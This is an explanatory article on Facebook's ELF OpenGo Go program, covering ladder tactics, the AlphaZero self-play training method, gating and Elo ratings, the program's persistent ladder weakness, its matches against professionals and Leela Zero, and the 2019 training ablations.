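# ELF OpenGo: what its training showed about ladders and fluctuating strength in Go programs

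## Go, ladders and how a program learns by playing itself

ELF OpenGo is a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers at Facebook AI Research built it to reproduce the AlphaZero method with public code. The company DeepMind had used that method to train programs to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program also reached a superhuman level, but that its strength rose and fell from one saved version to the next. It also never fully mastered ladders, a way of capturing stones that beginners learn in their first lessons.

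Both observations depend on details of the game and of the training method. A ladder can let a single stone in one corner decide a fight in the opposite corner. No one teaches an AlphaZero program about this. It starts with random moves and learns entirely from games against itself.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession or one resigns.

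A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines of the grid; diagonal neighbours do not count. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player captures an enemy chain by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole chain from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. Its owner can try to save it by extending it to reach new liberties or by capturing some of the surrounding stones. A chain that surrounds two separate empty points, called "eyes", cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The rules also forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

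Programs of the AlphaZero type use area scoring, as in the Chinese rules, where a player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives bonus points, called komi. Komi is typically 5.5 to 8 points (Müller 2001, *Computer Go Glossary*), and in computer Go it is usually 7.5. The half point rules out ties. With a komi of 7.5, if every intersection belongs to one player or the other, Black needs 185 of the 361 to win and White needs 177.

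### A ladder, move by move

Go notation letters the columns A to T from left to right, leaving out I, and numbers the rows 1 to 19 from the bottom. *Capturing Stones*, an online introduction to Go, starts its example of a ladder with six stones near the lower left corner. White has stones at D4 and E4, and Black has stones at C4, D3, D5 and E3. The two white stones form one chain with two liberties, E5 and F4, and it is Black's turn.

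Black can give atari on either point, but only F4 works. If Black plays E5, White extends to F4, has three liberties and escapes. If Black plays F4, White has to extend to E5, which leaves it only two liberties, F5 and E6. Atari from F5 would then let White escape through E6 with three liberties, while atari from E6 forces White to F5, again with two, F6 and G5. The pattern then repeats along the diagonal: Black G5, White F6; Black F7, White G6; Black H6, White G7.

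*Tesujis and techniques*, a lesson from the online Go server Pandanet, gives the rule for the chaser in a ladder, which is to keep chasing from the side towards which the opponent is escaping. As Black chases, White's chain climbs like a staircase towards the upper right corner, growing by one stone a turn and never having more than two liberties on Black's turn. At the edge of the board, White's last move, at T18, leaves the chain with one liberty, the corner point T19, and Black captures the chain by playing there. On an otherwise empty board, the sequence lasts 57 moves and Black captures 30 stones.

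Amateurs can read a ladder 57 moves ahead because almost every move is forced, which leaves few alternatives to track. The Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023) describes a shortcut in which players imagine sliding the stones near the far end of the ladder back along the diagonal to the middle of the board, then read the ladder from there. This lets someone who has seen a few ladders skip most of the moves.

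### How one distant stone reverses the result

Now suppose White has one more stone on the board before the chase begins, at Q15, eleven lines to the right of E4 and eleven lines above it. The position near the start is the same, and so are the first forty or so moves. But when White plays P15, the running chain connects to the stone at Q15 and has three liberties, at P16, Q16 and R15. Black cannot give atari in one move, so the chase ends, and the stone at Q15 is called a ladder breaker.

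The white stone's exact position matters. A white stone at R14 would also break this ladder, because Black's stone at Q14 would fall into atari as the staircase went past, and White could capture it instead of running. If the white stone were one line lower, at R13, the ladder would work again. Pandanet's exercises show this by shifting a white stone one line at a time, then adding a black stone beside it that restores the ladder. So a player has to work out what happens where the ladder meets the other stones, not just check whether the diagonal is clear.

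A failed ladder harms the attacker far more than the escape of two stones would by itself. In the example, Black has spent 21 moves building two broken lines of single stones on either side of White's staircase, none of them connected to the next. Once the ladder has passed, the black stones at E6 and F7 have two liberties each and share one of them, E7. A white stone at E7 puts both in atari, and Black can save only one. The same weakness recurs along both lines. Matthews, in *Ladders and Nets*, calls such double threats a quick way for Black to lose the game. The opposite misjudgement is just as damaging, because a player who keeps running from a ladder that works gives the opponent more stones to capture.

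Ladders therefore influence moves long before anyone plays one out. In an amateur game analysed by the Australian Go Association, the players follow a standard corner sequence of 22 moves in the lower right. The sequence is sound for White only if a ladder works, and a black stone at C16, diagonally across the board, breaks that ladder. Players also place ladder breakers on purpose, choosing a point that also makes another threat. The opponent captures the chased stones, and the player who placed the breaker gets two moves in a row in the far corner as compensation. Tian and colleagues give an example of the basic error, in which their program, playing Black, wrongly predicted a gain from a ladder whose outcome depended on stones far from its start.

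### Policy and value

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 after training partly on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a system that starts with an untrained neural network, combines it with a search algorithm, plays against itself and adjusts the network to match what happened in those games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then simplified the method and applied it to three games under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

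The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the papers write together as θ. Its input is a stack of 17 grids the size of the board. Sixteen mark the two players' stones in the current position and the seven before it, and the last marks whose turn it is. Most of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each layer passes small filters over the board and applies the same weights at every point, so the network can recognise a pattern in one corner that it learned in another. Silver and colleagues consider Go well suited to this design, because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and liberties depend on adjacent points. But a single layer relates a point only to its near surroundings, so information about a stone like the one at Q15 has to pass through many layers before it can affect the network's assessment of E4.

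The layers are grouped into residual blocks. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which keeps very deep networks trainable. The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days had 20 blocks with 256 filters per layer.

The network produces two outputs. The policy, p, assigns a probability to each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and the pass). The value, V, is a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) that estimates the result for the player to move. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

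### The search

The program does not play straight from the policy. It first looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, usually shortened to MCTS, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. One pass of the search is a rollout. (In older Go programs the word meant a fast random game played to the end. AlphaGo Zero and its descendants play no such games and rely on the network's value instead.)

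A rollout starts at the current position and chooses a move at each position in the tree until it reaches one that is not yet there. The program adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy gives the starting probabilities for the moves from there. The program then adds the value to the running average of every move on the path back to the root. The value's sign flips at each step, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

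The choice of move on the way down follows a formula known as PUCT. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a version of it in his description of KataGo, a later and more efficient Go program. In position s the search picks the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the rollouts that have gone through move a, from the viewpoint of the player to move. P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to a. N(s, a) is the number of rollouts that have taken a, and Σ N(s, b), summed over all legal moves b, is the number that have moved on from s. The constant c_puct sets the weight of exploration relative to the results so far.

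For example, suppose 100 rollouts have passed through a position and c_puct is 1.5. The policy gives move A 60%, and A has had 80 rollouts with an average value of 0.10. The policy gives move B 5%, and B has had three rollouts with an average of 0.05. The formula scores A at 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21 and B at 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.24, so the next rollout tries B. If B's average stays the same, its score then drops to 0.20 and the search returns to A. The search therefore tries a rarely visited move occasionally, and tries it more often only if its rollouts return good values.

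This makes the policy very important for ladders. Wu notes that when all values are equal, the search divides its rollouts roughly in proportion to the policy. In a search of 1,600 rollouts, AlphaGo Zero's setting, about eight would then reach the end of a ladder of 50 forced moves if the policy gave the correct move 90% at every step. At 80%, practically none would. Actual searches do better than this, because values do not stay equal and the search gives more rollouts to promising lines. Still, a rollout that stops halfway through the ladder returns the network's evaluation of an unfinished ladder, and if that evaluation doesn't account for the ladder breaker, the search won't either.

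After the rollouts, the program turns the visit counts at the root into new move probabilities, π. A move that took 70% of the rollouts gets 0.7. For variety, AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each training game at random according to π, and after that it played the most visited move. During training the program also mixes random noise into the policy at the root, at a weight of 25%, so that moves with almost no probability are sometimes tried.

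### The loss and the training loop

The search is useful for training because π is usually better than p. It starts from the policy and corrects it with the help of hundreds of looks ahead. The network can therefore learn from its own search. Each position from a finished game supplies two targets: the probabilities π that the search produced there, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

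J(θ) = (V − z)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The papers write the middle term as a product of vectors, π·log p, which is the same sum over all moves a.

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted a value of 0.8 and the player lost, the term is 1.8², or 3.24. If it had predicted −0.8, the term would have been 0.04. The middle term is smallest when the policy equals the search's probabilities. If the search assigned a move 0.7 and the policy assigned it 0.1, that move adds 1.61 to the loss; if the policy had also assigned it 0.7, the move would have added 0.25. The last term, the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant c, discourages extreme parameter values.

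Wu points out that the policy gets a fresh target at every move, but the value gets only one noisy bit of information per game. If a player loses by half a point after 250 moves, one of which was a misread ladder, z is the same for all of that player's positions and does not single out the ladder.

The program stores finished games in a replay buffer, a queue that drops the oldest game whenever a new one arrives. AlphaGo Zero's buffer held the latest 500,000 games. Training draws random batches of positions, called minibatches, from the buffer. In AlphaGo Zero, each minibatch had 2,048 positions. For each one, the training program computes the loss and adjusts θ slightly to lower it, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Successive positions of one game are nearly identical, and Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on learning in games, explains that such correlations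 easily make this kind of training diverge. Drawing positions at random from a large buffer reduces these correlations.

The whole cycle runs as follows:

1. Many copies of the program play games against themselves with a recent network, searching at every move.
2. They send the moves, the search probabilities and the results to the replay buffer.
3. A training program draws minibatches from the buffer and updates the network.
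4. The updated network goes back to the copies that play the games.

If all goes well, a better policy improves the search, which then provides better targets for the policy. Plaat treats stability as the main problem of the design. The network's training data come from its own play, so a change in the network also changes the data used to train later networks. The rules are the only outside check. If the search overlooks a tactic, π will not reflect it, and if neither side ever punishes the oversight, the game results will not reveal it either.

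### Gating

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in step 4. Every 1,000 minibatches, AlphaGo Zero saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network at that point, and played 400 games between it and the current best network. The checkpoint replaced the best network in generating training games only if it won at least 55% of those games. This procedure is called gating. AlphaZero dropped it. It updated a single network continually and used the latest parameters to generate games, whether or not they played better than the previous ones.

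The gate was fairly strict. Over 400 games between equally strong networks, the score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so a checkpoint no better than the current network would pass roughly one time in forty. But the gate tests a checkpoint against only one opponent, so it can miss the loss of a skill that isn't needed to beat that opponent. Plaat relays the AlphaGo Zero team's report that its training progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting of earlier skills seen in previous work. That fits the idea that gating steadies training, but one successful run cannot show that the gate was the cause. Removing the gate simplifies the system and eliminates the test games, but it also lets a bad checkpoint start filling the replay buffer at once.

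### Elo ratings

To say how much stronger one checkpoint is than another, researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference counts, and adding 1,000 points to everyone changes nothing. Turned around, a win rate w corresponds to a lead of 400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would more than double every difference; the customary scale uses 10.)

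| Win rate | Rating difference |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 70 points |
| 70% | about 150 points |
| 90% | about 380 points |

The 55% win rate that AlphaGo Zero required before accepting a new network corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. Plaat estimates that search added around 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's strength. Taken literally, that means the network playing straight from its policy would win about one game in 100,000 against the same network with search.

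Ratings from short matches are imprecise. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which gives it an estimated lead of 70 Elo points. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 145 points.

The Elo formula also gives each player a single number, which assumes that strength carries over from opponent to opponent. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. This may not hold for Go programs, and playing more games won't fix the problem. If C usually beats A instead, the results are non-transitive and no set of Elo ratings can reproduce them. This is one reason Tian and colleagues also used Nash averaging, a method that rates each player against a mixture of all the others. The risk is greatest when a long series of checkpoints is rated by playing each one only against its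 predecessor, because each can beat the one before it while the last still loses to a much earlier one.

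## 2017 and 2018: AlphaGo Zero's late ladders and Facebook's first model

DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, in *Nature* in October 2017. In it, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the parts of Go that the program worked out for itself, starting from random play, including openings, life and death, capturing races and the endgame. They were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders (*shicho* in Japanese), one of the first things a human player learns, only "much later in training".

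The paper contains nothing else about when or how the program learned ladders. It does record the hour at which each of five standard corner sequences first appeared in self-play, and it prints games from three stages of the three-day run. After 3 hours the program grabs stones like a beginner, and after 19 hours it shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory. For ladders the paper gives no time, no test positions and no criterion for "understood". AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Without a time for ladders, it is impossible to tell whether the program could read them when it overtook its predecessor, or how much the gap in its knowledge weakened its play. It is also unclear whether the program ever read long ladders reliably or just stopped making obvious mistakes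 with them.

AlphaGo Zero plays well in countless positions it has never encountered, so it must generalise somehow, but it was slow to do so with ladders. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* says that human novices extrapolate a ladder's repeating pattern, while AlphaGo Zero cannot extrapolate and tries out moves semi-randomly. An inability to extrapolate would also hurt the program's play in other unfamiliar positions, so it doesn't explain why ladders in particular took so long to learn.

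### Explanations from other Go programmers

Go programmers on the computer-go mailing list discussed the remark that same week. One pointed out that in self-play the opponent is just as bad at ladders. If neither side can read them, the outcome of a ladder that decides the game is practically random. A player who misjudges ladders loses nothing on average, because the opponent misjudges them equally often.

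Suppose a ladder decides the game and the network cannot tell working ladders from broken ones. Its best value prediction is then 0, and the loss defined in the previous section is 1 whoever wins.

This explanation must be incomplete, because a stone that both players can see determines the outcome, even though it looks random to them. If Black wins whenever Q15 is empty and loses whenever White has a stone there, the stored games contain the information the network needs, and using it would bring the loss down from 1 towards 0. So something must either spoil that information or stop the network from using it. Bad play would spoil it, because if the players have a 90% chance of finding the right move at each of 20 steps, only 12% of ladders reach their proper end, and the distant stone becomes a very noisy predictor of the result.

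The same subscriber also said the network might fail to use the information because ladders, unlike almost everything else in Go, are not local. AlphaGo Zero's filters are three points wide, so the ladder breaker at Q15 is at least 11 layers away from E4. A network of 20 residual blocks has about 40 such layers, enough to cover that distance, but they also have to trace the ladder's zigzag path and compute what happens where it meets other stones.

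The subscriber added that ladders are hard to learn in small steps. In life and death, a program can start with simple groups and move on to difficult ones, but following the first ten moves of a ladder correctly helps little if the eleventh is wrong. But ladders that start near the edge last only a few moves, so they should serve as easy cases. The argument therefore also assumes that skill at short ladders does not carry over to long ones, and nobody on the list had evidence for that.

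Another subscriber suspected that the problem lay in how the program receives the board. The subscriber proposed collecting positions where the network's evaluation was badly wrong, finding what they had in common and giving the network that feature as an extra input. The subscriber expected this search to turn up the idea of a ladder breaker. DeepMind had deliberately avoided such help. Silver and colleagues report that the only knowledge of Go they built into the program was the rules, the scoring, and the board's shape and symmetries.

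### Why nobody could check

Choosing between these explanations would have required testing the network on ladder positions, but nobody outside DeepMind had it. In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, his slides about Facebook's project, Tian sums up the AlphaGo Zero release as "Impressive Results, No code, No model" and asks, among other questions, how the program solved the ladder problem.

The alternative was to train a new network from the published description. Tian estimates that generating AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million self-play games would take 15.5 years on a single GPU, the type of graphics processor that most researchers use for neural networks. The figure follows from games of 250 moves at 0.4 seconds a move, the speed that DeepMind reported. Finishing in three days at that speed would take about 1,900 processors working in parallel. DeepMind used its parent company's chips, called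 TPUs. Tian and colleagues found that one of Facebook's GPUs generated moves at roughly half the speed of a TPU, which would double the 15.5 years.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, rebuilt the network and timed it on a consumer graphics card. In *Zero performance*, Pascutto (2017) estimated that the training would take about 1,700 machine-years, or 20 to 170 years for a volunteer effort with between 10 and 80 participants. He asked readers to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100. His estimate is about 100 times Tian's, and the published details were not enough to show which was closer to the computation DeepMind actually used. The University of Alberta's *what we don't know*, a page of course notes on AlphaGo Zero, listed the number of machines that generated the program's games among its open items.

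Pascutto started the volunteer project anyway, under the name Leela Zero, and made it feasible with smaller networks. By May 2018 it had played about 7 million games. It also had trouble with ladders. In January 2018 members of Life in 19x19, an online forum for Go players, discussed a game in which Leela Zero had mishandled them against a human opponent. One member had expected the network to learn the limits of its reading through self-play and so avoid unclear ladders. Bill Spight, in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), suggested "mutual blindness", in which neither copy of the program can tell whether a ladder works, so neither plays it out and the program does not learn. This differs slightly from the coin-toss explanation, in which ladders are played but give noisy results, because the training games would hardly contain ladders at all. Either way, a second program had the same difficulty, so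 it was not peculiar to DeepMind's code.

### The April 2018 prototype

Facebook AI Research had the computing power that the volunteers lacked. The team began its reproduction in early 2018 and had a network ready for professional opponents by April. It released the code and the trained network on 2 May.

This prototype model has 20 residual blocks, like the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but 224 filters per layer instead of 256, so it has about three quarters as many weights. According to a forum summary from the week of the release, Facebook trained it for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, or about 77 GPU-years.

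Tian and colleagues describe the training method only as an experimental hybrid of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The two differ mainly in gating, and Tian's slides show that the team's first distributed system used gating, with AlphaGo Zero's 55% threshold and about 100 GPUs used only for test matches. A later version of the system could run with or without the gate. The paper does not explain how the prototype combined the two methods. One reason to leave this out is that the team changed the code while the network was training, so no single program would reproduce the network.

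Anyone can therefore download the prototype and test its strength, but its training can't be rerun to find out where that strength or its mistakes came from. So the team trained another network from scratch for the 2019 paper and kept the prototype as a fixed opponent of known quality. Facebook AI Research (2019) acknowledged that even with the code released, most researchers would still lack the computing resources to repeat the work.

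### Twenty games against professionals

The team invited four Korean professionals and played five games against each.

| Player | World rank | Rating | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Ji-seok | 3 | 3590 | 5–0 |
| Shin Jin-seo | 5 | 3570 | 5–0 |
| Park Yeonghun | 23 | 3481 | 5–0 |
| Choi Cheolhan | 30 | 3466 | 5–0 |

The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 rollouts, or 50 times the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero used per move in self-play. It did not calculate during the opponent's turn. The professionals could think for as long as they liked, and most games took three to four hours, the longest more than six. Facebook paid all four players and offered a significant bonus for a win. The games followed Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. The program led 14 to 0 when *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the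 release, and the final score was 20 to 0.

If the program had the same chance of winning each game and the games were independent, winning all 20 rules out a win rate below 86% at 95% confidence. An 86% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 320 Elo points over the four players, whose ratings averaged roughly 3,530. This gives a cautious estimate of about 3,850 for the program, well above the 3,661 that the Economist article of the previous autumn gave for Ke Jie, then the strongest human player. The word "superhuman" is therefore justified for the program at 80,000 rollouts per move. The evidence for its lead over any single player is much weaker, because five straight wins rule out only win rates below 55%.

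Tian and colleagues credit all 20 wins to the prototype, but a strong British amateur who writes as Uberdude noted in the forum summary, *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, that a weaker version played the program's first two games. Leaving those games out would lower the bound only from 86% to 85%. Tian's slides also mention 27 straight wins against Taiwanese professionals with only about 2,000 rollouts per move, but don't identify the players or the network.

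### The match with Leela Zero

Leela Zero was the strongest Go program with public code at the time. The team used its network of 25 April 2018, which has 15 blocks and 192 filters, and gave both programs 50 seconds per move. Facebook first announced that its program had won 200 to 0. A day later Tian and Zitnick issued a correction, explaining that a flaw in the set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended and that a new series under equal conditions had ended 198 to 2. The paper reports a longer record of 980 to 18, a win rate of 98.2% and a lead of about 700 Elo points.

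Uberdude's impression from the games was that Leela Zero, which lost this match, read ladders better than ELF OpenGo, at least in some situations. He found that Leela Zero won one of its 18 victories because ELF OpenGo misread a ladder. In the same thread, hydrogenpi7 described Facebook's network as even more prone to ladder mistakes than Leela Zero's when it had fewer rollouts. Neither of them counted the mistakes. If they were right, ELF OpenGo was much stronger overall without being correspondingly better at ladders, and its overall rating didn't show this.

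### Sudden drops in the predicted value

The professional games contain traces of the same weakness. Tian and colleagues plot the program's value after every move in eight of the 20 games, two per player, with the players' names removed. The value falls abruptly in several places, which they take as signs of "various weaknesses", giving ladders as their example.

A sudden drop in value points to a mistake by the program, no matter who has just moved. If the program's estimates were perfect, its own best move would leave the value unchanged, and the opponent's reply could only keep it level or raise it. A fall from 0.6 to −0.2, for example, or from an 80% chance of winning to 40%, means that the program has just played a bad move or that its earlier estimate was too high. Ladders easily cause overestimates, because at the start of a long one most rollouts stop partway. A few forced moves later,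 when those stones are already on the board, the search can reach the end of the ladder and the value collapses.

The curves alone cannot show that a ladder caused any particular drop, and the paper does not break the drops down by cause. Finding the cause requires looking at the games, as Uberdude did with the fourth of those published. The program tried to run from a ladder that worked for its opponent, and the professional captured two stones in a tortoise shell, a solid and influential shape. The recorded value swung widely. Uberdude considered the charitable explanation that the program had meant the move as a probe to make a later ladder breaker more effective, but he rejected it because the move gave up too much and the swings looked like confusion.

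After the capture, the program's value estimate showed it behind, but the professional soon fell behind again. Tian and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally: the human players gained advantages from the program's mistakes but could not keep them. One reason may be that the program usually had a large lead already. jokkebk, an amateur who looked through about half of the published games, found that by the program's own estimate most of them were nearly lost for the human after 30 to 50 moves. When he checked one game with Leela Zero, a separate program, it reached a similar estimate 10 to 20 moves later.

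Another reason is that the program seldom got into such trouble. In his slides, Tian answers the question "Did we solve ladder?" with "no" and attributes the program's strength to its habit of choosing other moves that avoid ladders. Only two stones were lost in the game 4 ladder, compared with 30 in a ladder that runs across the whole board. The professionals also had just five games each and were playing to win, so they had little opportunity to search for a position that would repeatedly bring out the same error.

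According to Uberdude, a Facebook developer confirmed the trouble with ladders and said the team had added no special fix because it wanted the model to learn from the rules alone. This report is second-hand but agrees with the slides.

### Game 4 on later networks

Facebook later published two more networks. Go players call the May 2018 network v0, its successor v1, and the one released with the 2019 paper v2. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, from February 2019, Uberdude (2019) tested v1 and v2 on the ladder from game 4. After a few thousand rollouts, v1's first choice was still to run from the working ladder, while v2's was not. But running was briefly v2's first choice early in the search, and he thought v2 might still play it if the search stopped at a low count, such as 1,600 rollouts.

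One person made this observation informally on one position, and he did not report repeated trials. He also converted the networks to Leela Zero's format and ran them in its software, so the search was not Facebook's own. Conversion could fail badly, as it had in May 2018, when volunteers called off a match because their first converted version of the Facebook network was losing heavily. Pascutto's team announced a working conversion within days.

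If v2 reliably declines to run in game 4, it may be reading the ladder, or it may have learned to avoid running from ladders in general. One could test this by adding a ladder breaker to the position, which makes running correct, and checking whether v2 then runs. The releases also differed in ways unrelated to ladders. On an empty board, v0 gave Black a 49.2% chance of winning and v1 about 52%, according to *Learning Elfish*, another thread on the forum, while v2 favoured White again.

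Other users were not convinced that the problem was gone. One user in the thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* had seen v2 make questionable ladder moves in a couple of games against a newer Leela Zero, and asked whether anyone could confirm that v2 now read ladders correctly. The ELF OpenGo paper included a test on 100 ladder positions.

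## The 2019 training run and which settings mattered

The network tested on those 100 ladder positions came from the new training run by Tian and colleagues. Facebook AI Research released the run's 20 million games and 1,500 checkpoints so others can study the training without repeating it. The team also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and compare the results, to fill the gaps in DeepMind's descriptions and find out which settings the program's strength depended on.

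### Sixteen days on 2,000 GPUs

The new network has 20 residual blocks with 256 filters per layer, like the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days. Training had three stages of 500,000 minibatches each, at learning rates of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and the team stopped and restarted the system between stages. The 1.5 million minibatches contained about 3 billion positions. Throughout, the team used 2,000 GPUs to generate the games and one machine with eight GPUs to train the network.

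The run took 16 days, or about 88 GPU-years. Tian and colleagues write that the network was superhuman after nine days. If training ran at an even pace, it was near minibatch 840,000, in the second stage, on day 9, and it produced the final model, at minibatch 1.29 million, around day 14. The new network played no professionals, so the claim that it was superhuman rests on its results against the prototype, which had beaten four professionals.

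GPUs work efficiently only when they evaluate many positions at once, so each one ran 32 games in parallel and processed up to 128 positions per batch. Each GPU produced about one move per second across all its games, so a single game advanced one move every half minute and lasted around an hour. The training machine finished a new checkpoint every 10 to 15 minutes and the system passed it to games already in progress, so half a dozen networks might each play part of one game. Tian and colleagues report that this did little harm, without giving figures. They argue that the replay buffer mixes games from more than 25 checkpoints anyway.

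At that speed, 2,000 GPUs make about 2.8 billion moves in 16 days, or roughly 140 per game. Games played to the end are much longer, so many games must have ended in resignation. Resigning saves computation and gives the network more openings and middle games to learn from, but early in the run it also caused one of the faults described below.

### What DeepMind's papers left open

The table compares the settings for Go. "Not stated" marks details that Tian and colleagues could not find in DeepMind's papers.

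| Setting | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant c_puct | not stated | not stated | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss (keeps parallel rollouts apart) | not stated | not stated | 1 |
| Rollouts per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Learning rates | 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻², 2 × 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ |
| Replay buffer, in games | 500,000 | not stated | 500,000 |
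| Positions per minibatch | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Minibatches | 700,000 | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million | 20 million |
| Games per minibatch | 7 | 30 | 13 |
| Self-play hardware | not stated | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
| Training hardware | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs |
| Gate | 55% of test games | none | none |

The AlphaZero column follows the December 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, except for the learning rates, which come from Tian and colleagues. The preprint's learning rate starts at 0.2 and drops to 0.02, 0.002 and then 0.0002. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that training used 16 TPUs instead of 64, and took 13 days instead of 34 hours for the same 700,000 minibatches. They also explained that DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings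 by Bayesian optimization, an automated search for good values. The missing constants were therefore probably well chosen, and Facebook's team had to find its own by trial and error.

DeepMind published pseudocode with the later article, and erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, posted a copy that fills in two of the blanks. AlphaZero's replay buffer held a million games, twice as many as ELF OpenGo's. Its exploration constant was not constant at all. It grew with the number of visits N to a position:

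c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

This gives 1.33 after 1,600 visits and 2.87 after 80,000, the number of rollouts the prototype used against the professionals. ELF OpenGo kept 1.5 throughout. These numbers are comparable only if both programs use the same scale for values. The pseudocode turns a value v into 1 − v for the opponent, which implies a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1 to +1, the pseudocode's 1.25 would correspond to 2.5.

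The pseudocode also clarifies the policy targets. After move 30, AlphaGo Zero always played the most visited move, but Tian and colleagues could not tell whether the training target also put all its weight on that move from then on. They used the visit proportions for every move, as the pseudocode does.

ELF OpenGo also differs from AlphaZero in a way the table omits. AlphaZero assigns a value of 0 to any move the search has not yet tried. ELF OpenGo starts from an estimate instead, according to *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a general framework for such programs. The MiniZero framework does much the same, using the results of the moves already tried. The difference matters most for a player who is losing. If every move tried so far has a value near −0.6, hundreds of untried moves at 0 all look better, and the search spreads across them instead of looking further ahead.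 None of the ablations covers this choice.

### Exploration and virtual loss

In the first section's example, where move A has had 80 rollouts and move B has had three, B gets the next rollout with an exploration constant of 1.5. With 0.5, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.11, so the search stays with A. With 5.0, the scores are 0.47 and 0.68, and B gets the next two rollouts. With a low constant, the search can miss a good move that the policy underrates, while a high constant spreads the rollouts over so many moves that the search reads none of them deeply.

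Tian and colleagues trained networks with constants of 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0 in shortened runs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 290,000 minibatches. They then played the checkpoints against the prototype, and the network trained with 1.5 clearly did best. But the values tested were at least a factor of three apart, so the experiment can't show whether 1.5 is better than 1.0 or 2.5.

Virtual loss discourages threads that run rollouts in the same tree at once from all following the same path. Without it they would, because they use the same statistics to choose moves. Each thread temporarily counts a loss against every move on its path, then removes it when the network's evaluation arrives. If a move has had nine rollouts with an average of 0.20, one virtual loss lowers the average to 0.08 and five lower it to −0.23, so other threads are more likely to choose a different move.

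The team tested virtual loss settings without any training by having the prototype play itself, with a virtual loss of 1 on one side and a different value on the other.

| Virtual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a virtual loss of 1 | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

A value of 0.1 lowers the program's strength by about 220 Elo points, presumably because the threads keep searching the same moves. Large values push threads towards moves that the search results suggest are weak. The dip at 2 is hard to explain except as noise, and the paper does not give the number of games, so differences of a few points mean little. The best value should also depend on how many threads share a tree, so the table is of limited use for other programs.

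### Training without a gate

The most lopsided result concerns gating. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch for 12 hours (a day, according to Tian's slides), each with five blocks and 64 filters. One followed AlphaGo Zero's procedure and the other AlphaZero's, which has no gate. The ungated network then won 100 games to 0. At 95% confidence, its true win rate was at least 97%, a lead of about 600 Elo points or more.

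The team had expected AlphaZero's ungated method to do better because it wastes less time. In Facebook's gated system, every self-play machine abandoned its unfinished games when the server announced a new network. Training paused until enough new games had arrived. Each candidate network then had to play a test match, and if it failed, the server collected more games before training for another 1,000 minibatches. On the same hardware, the ungated system produced more than five times as many games.

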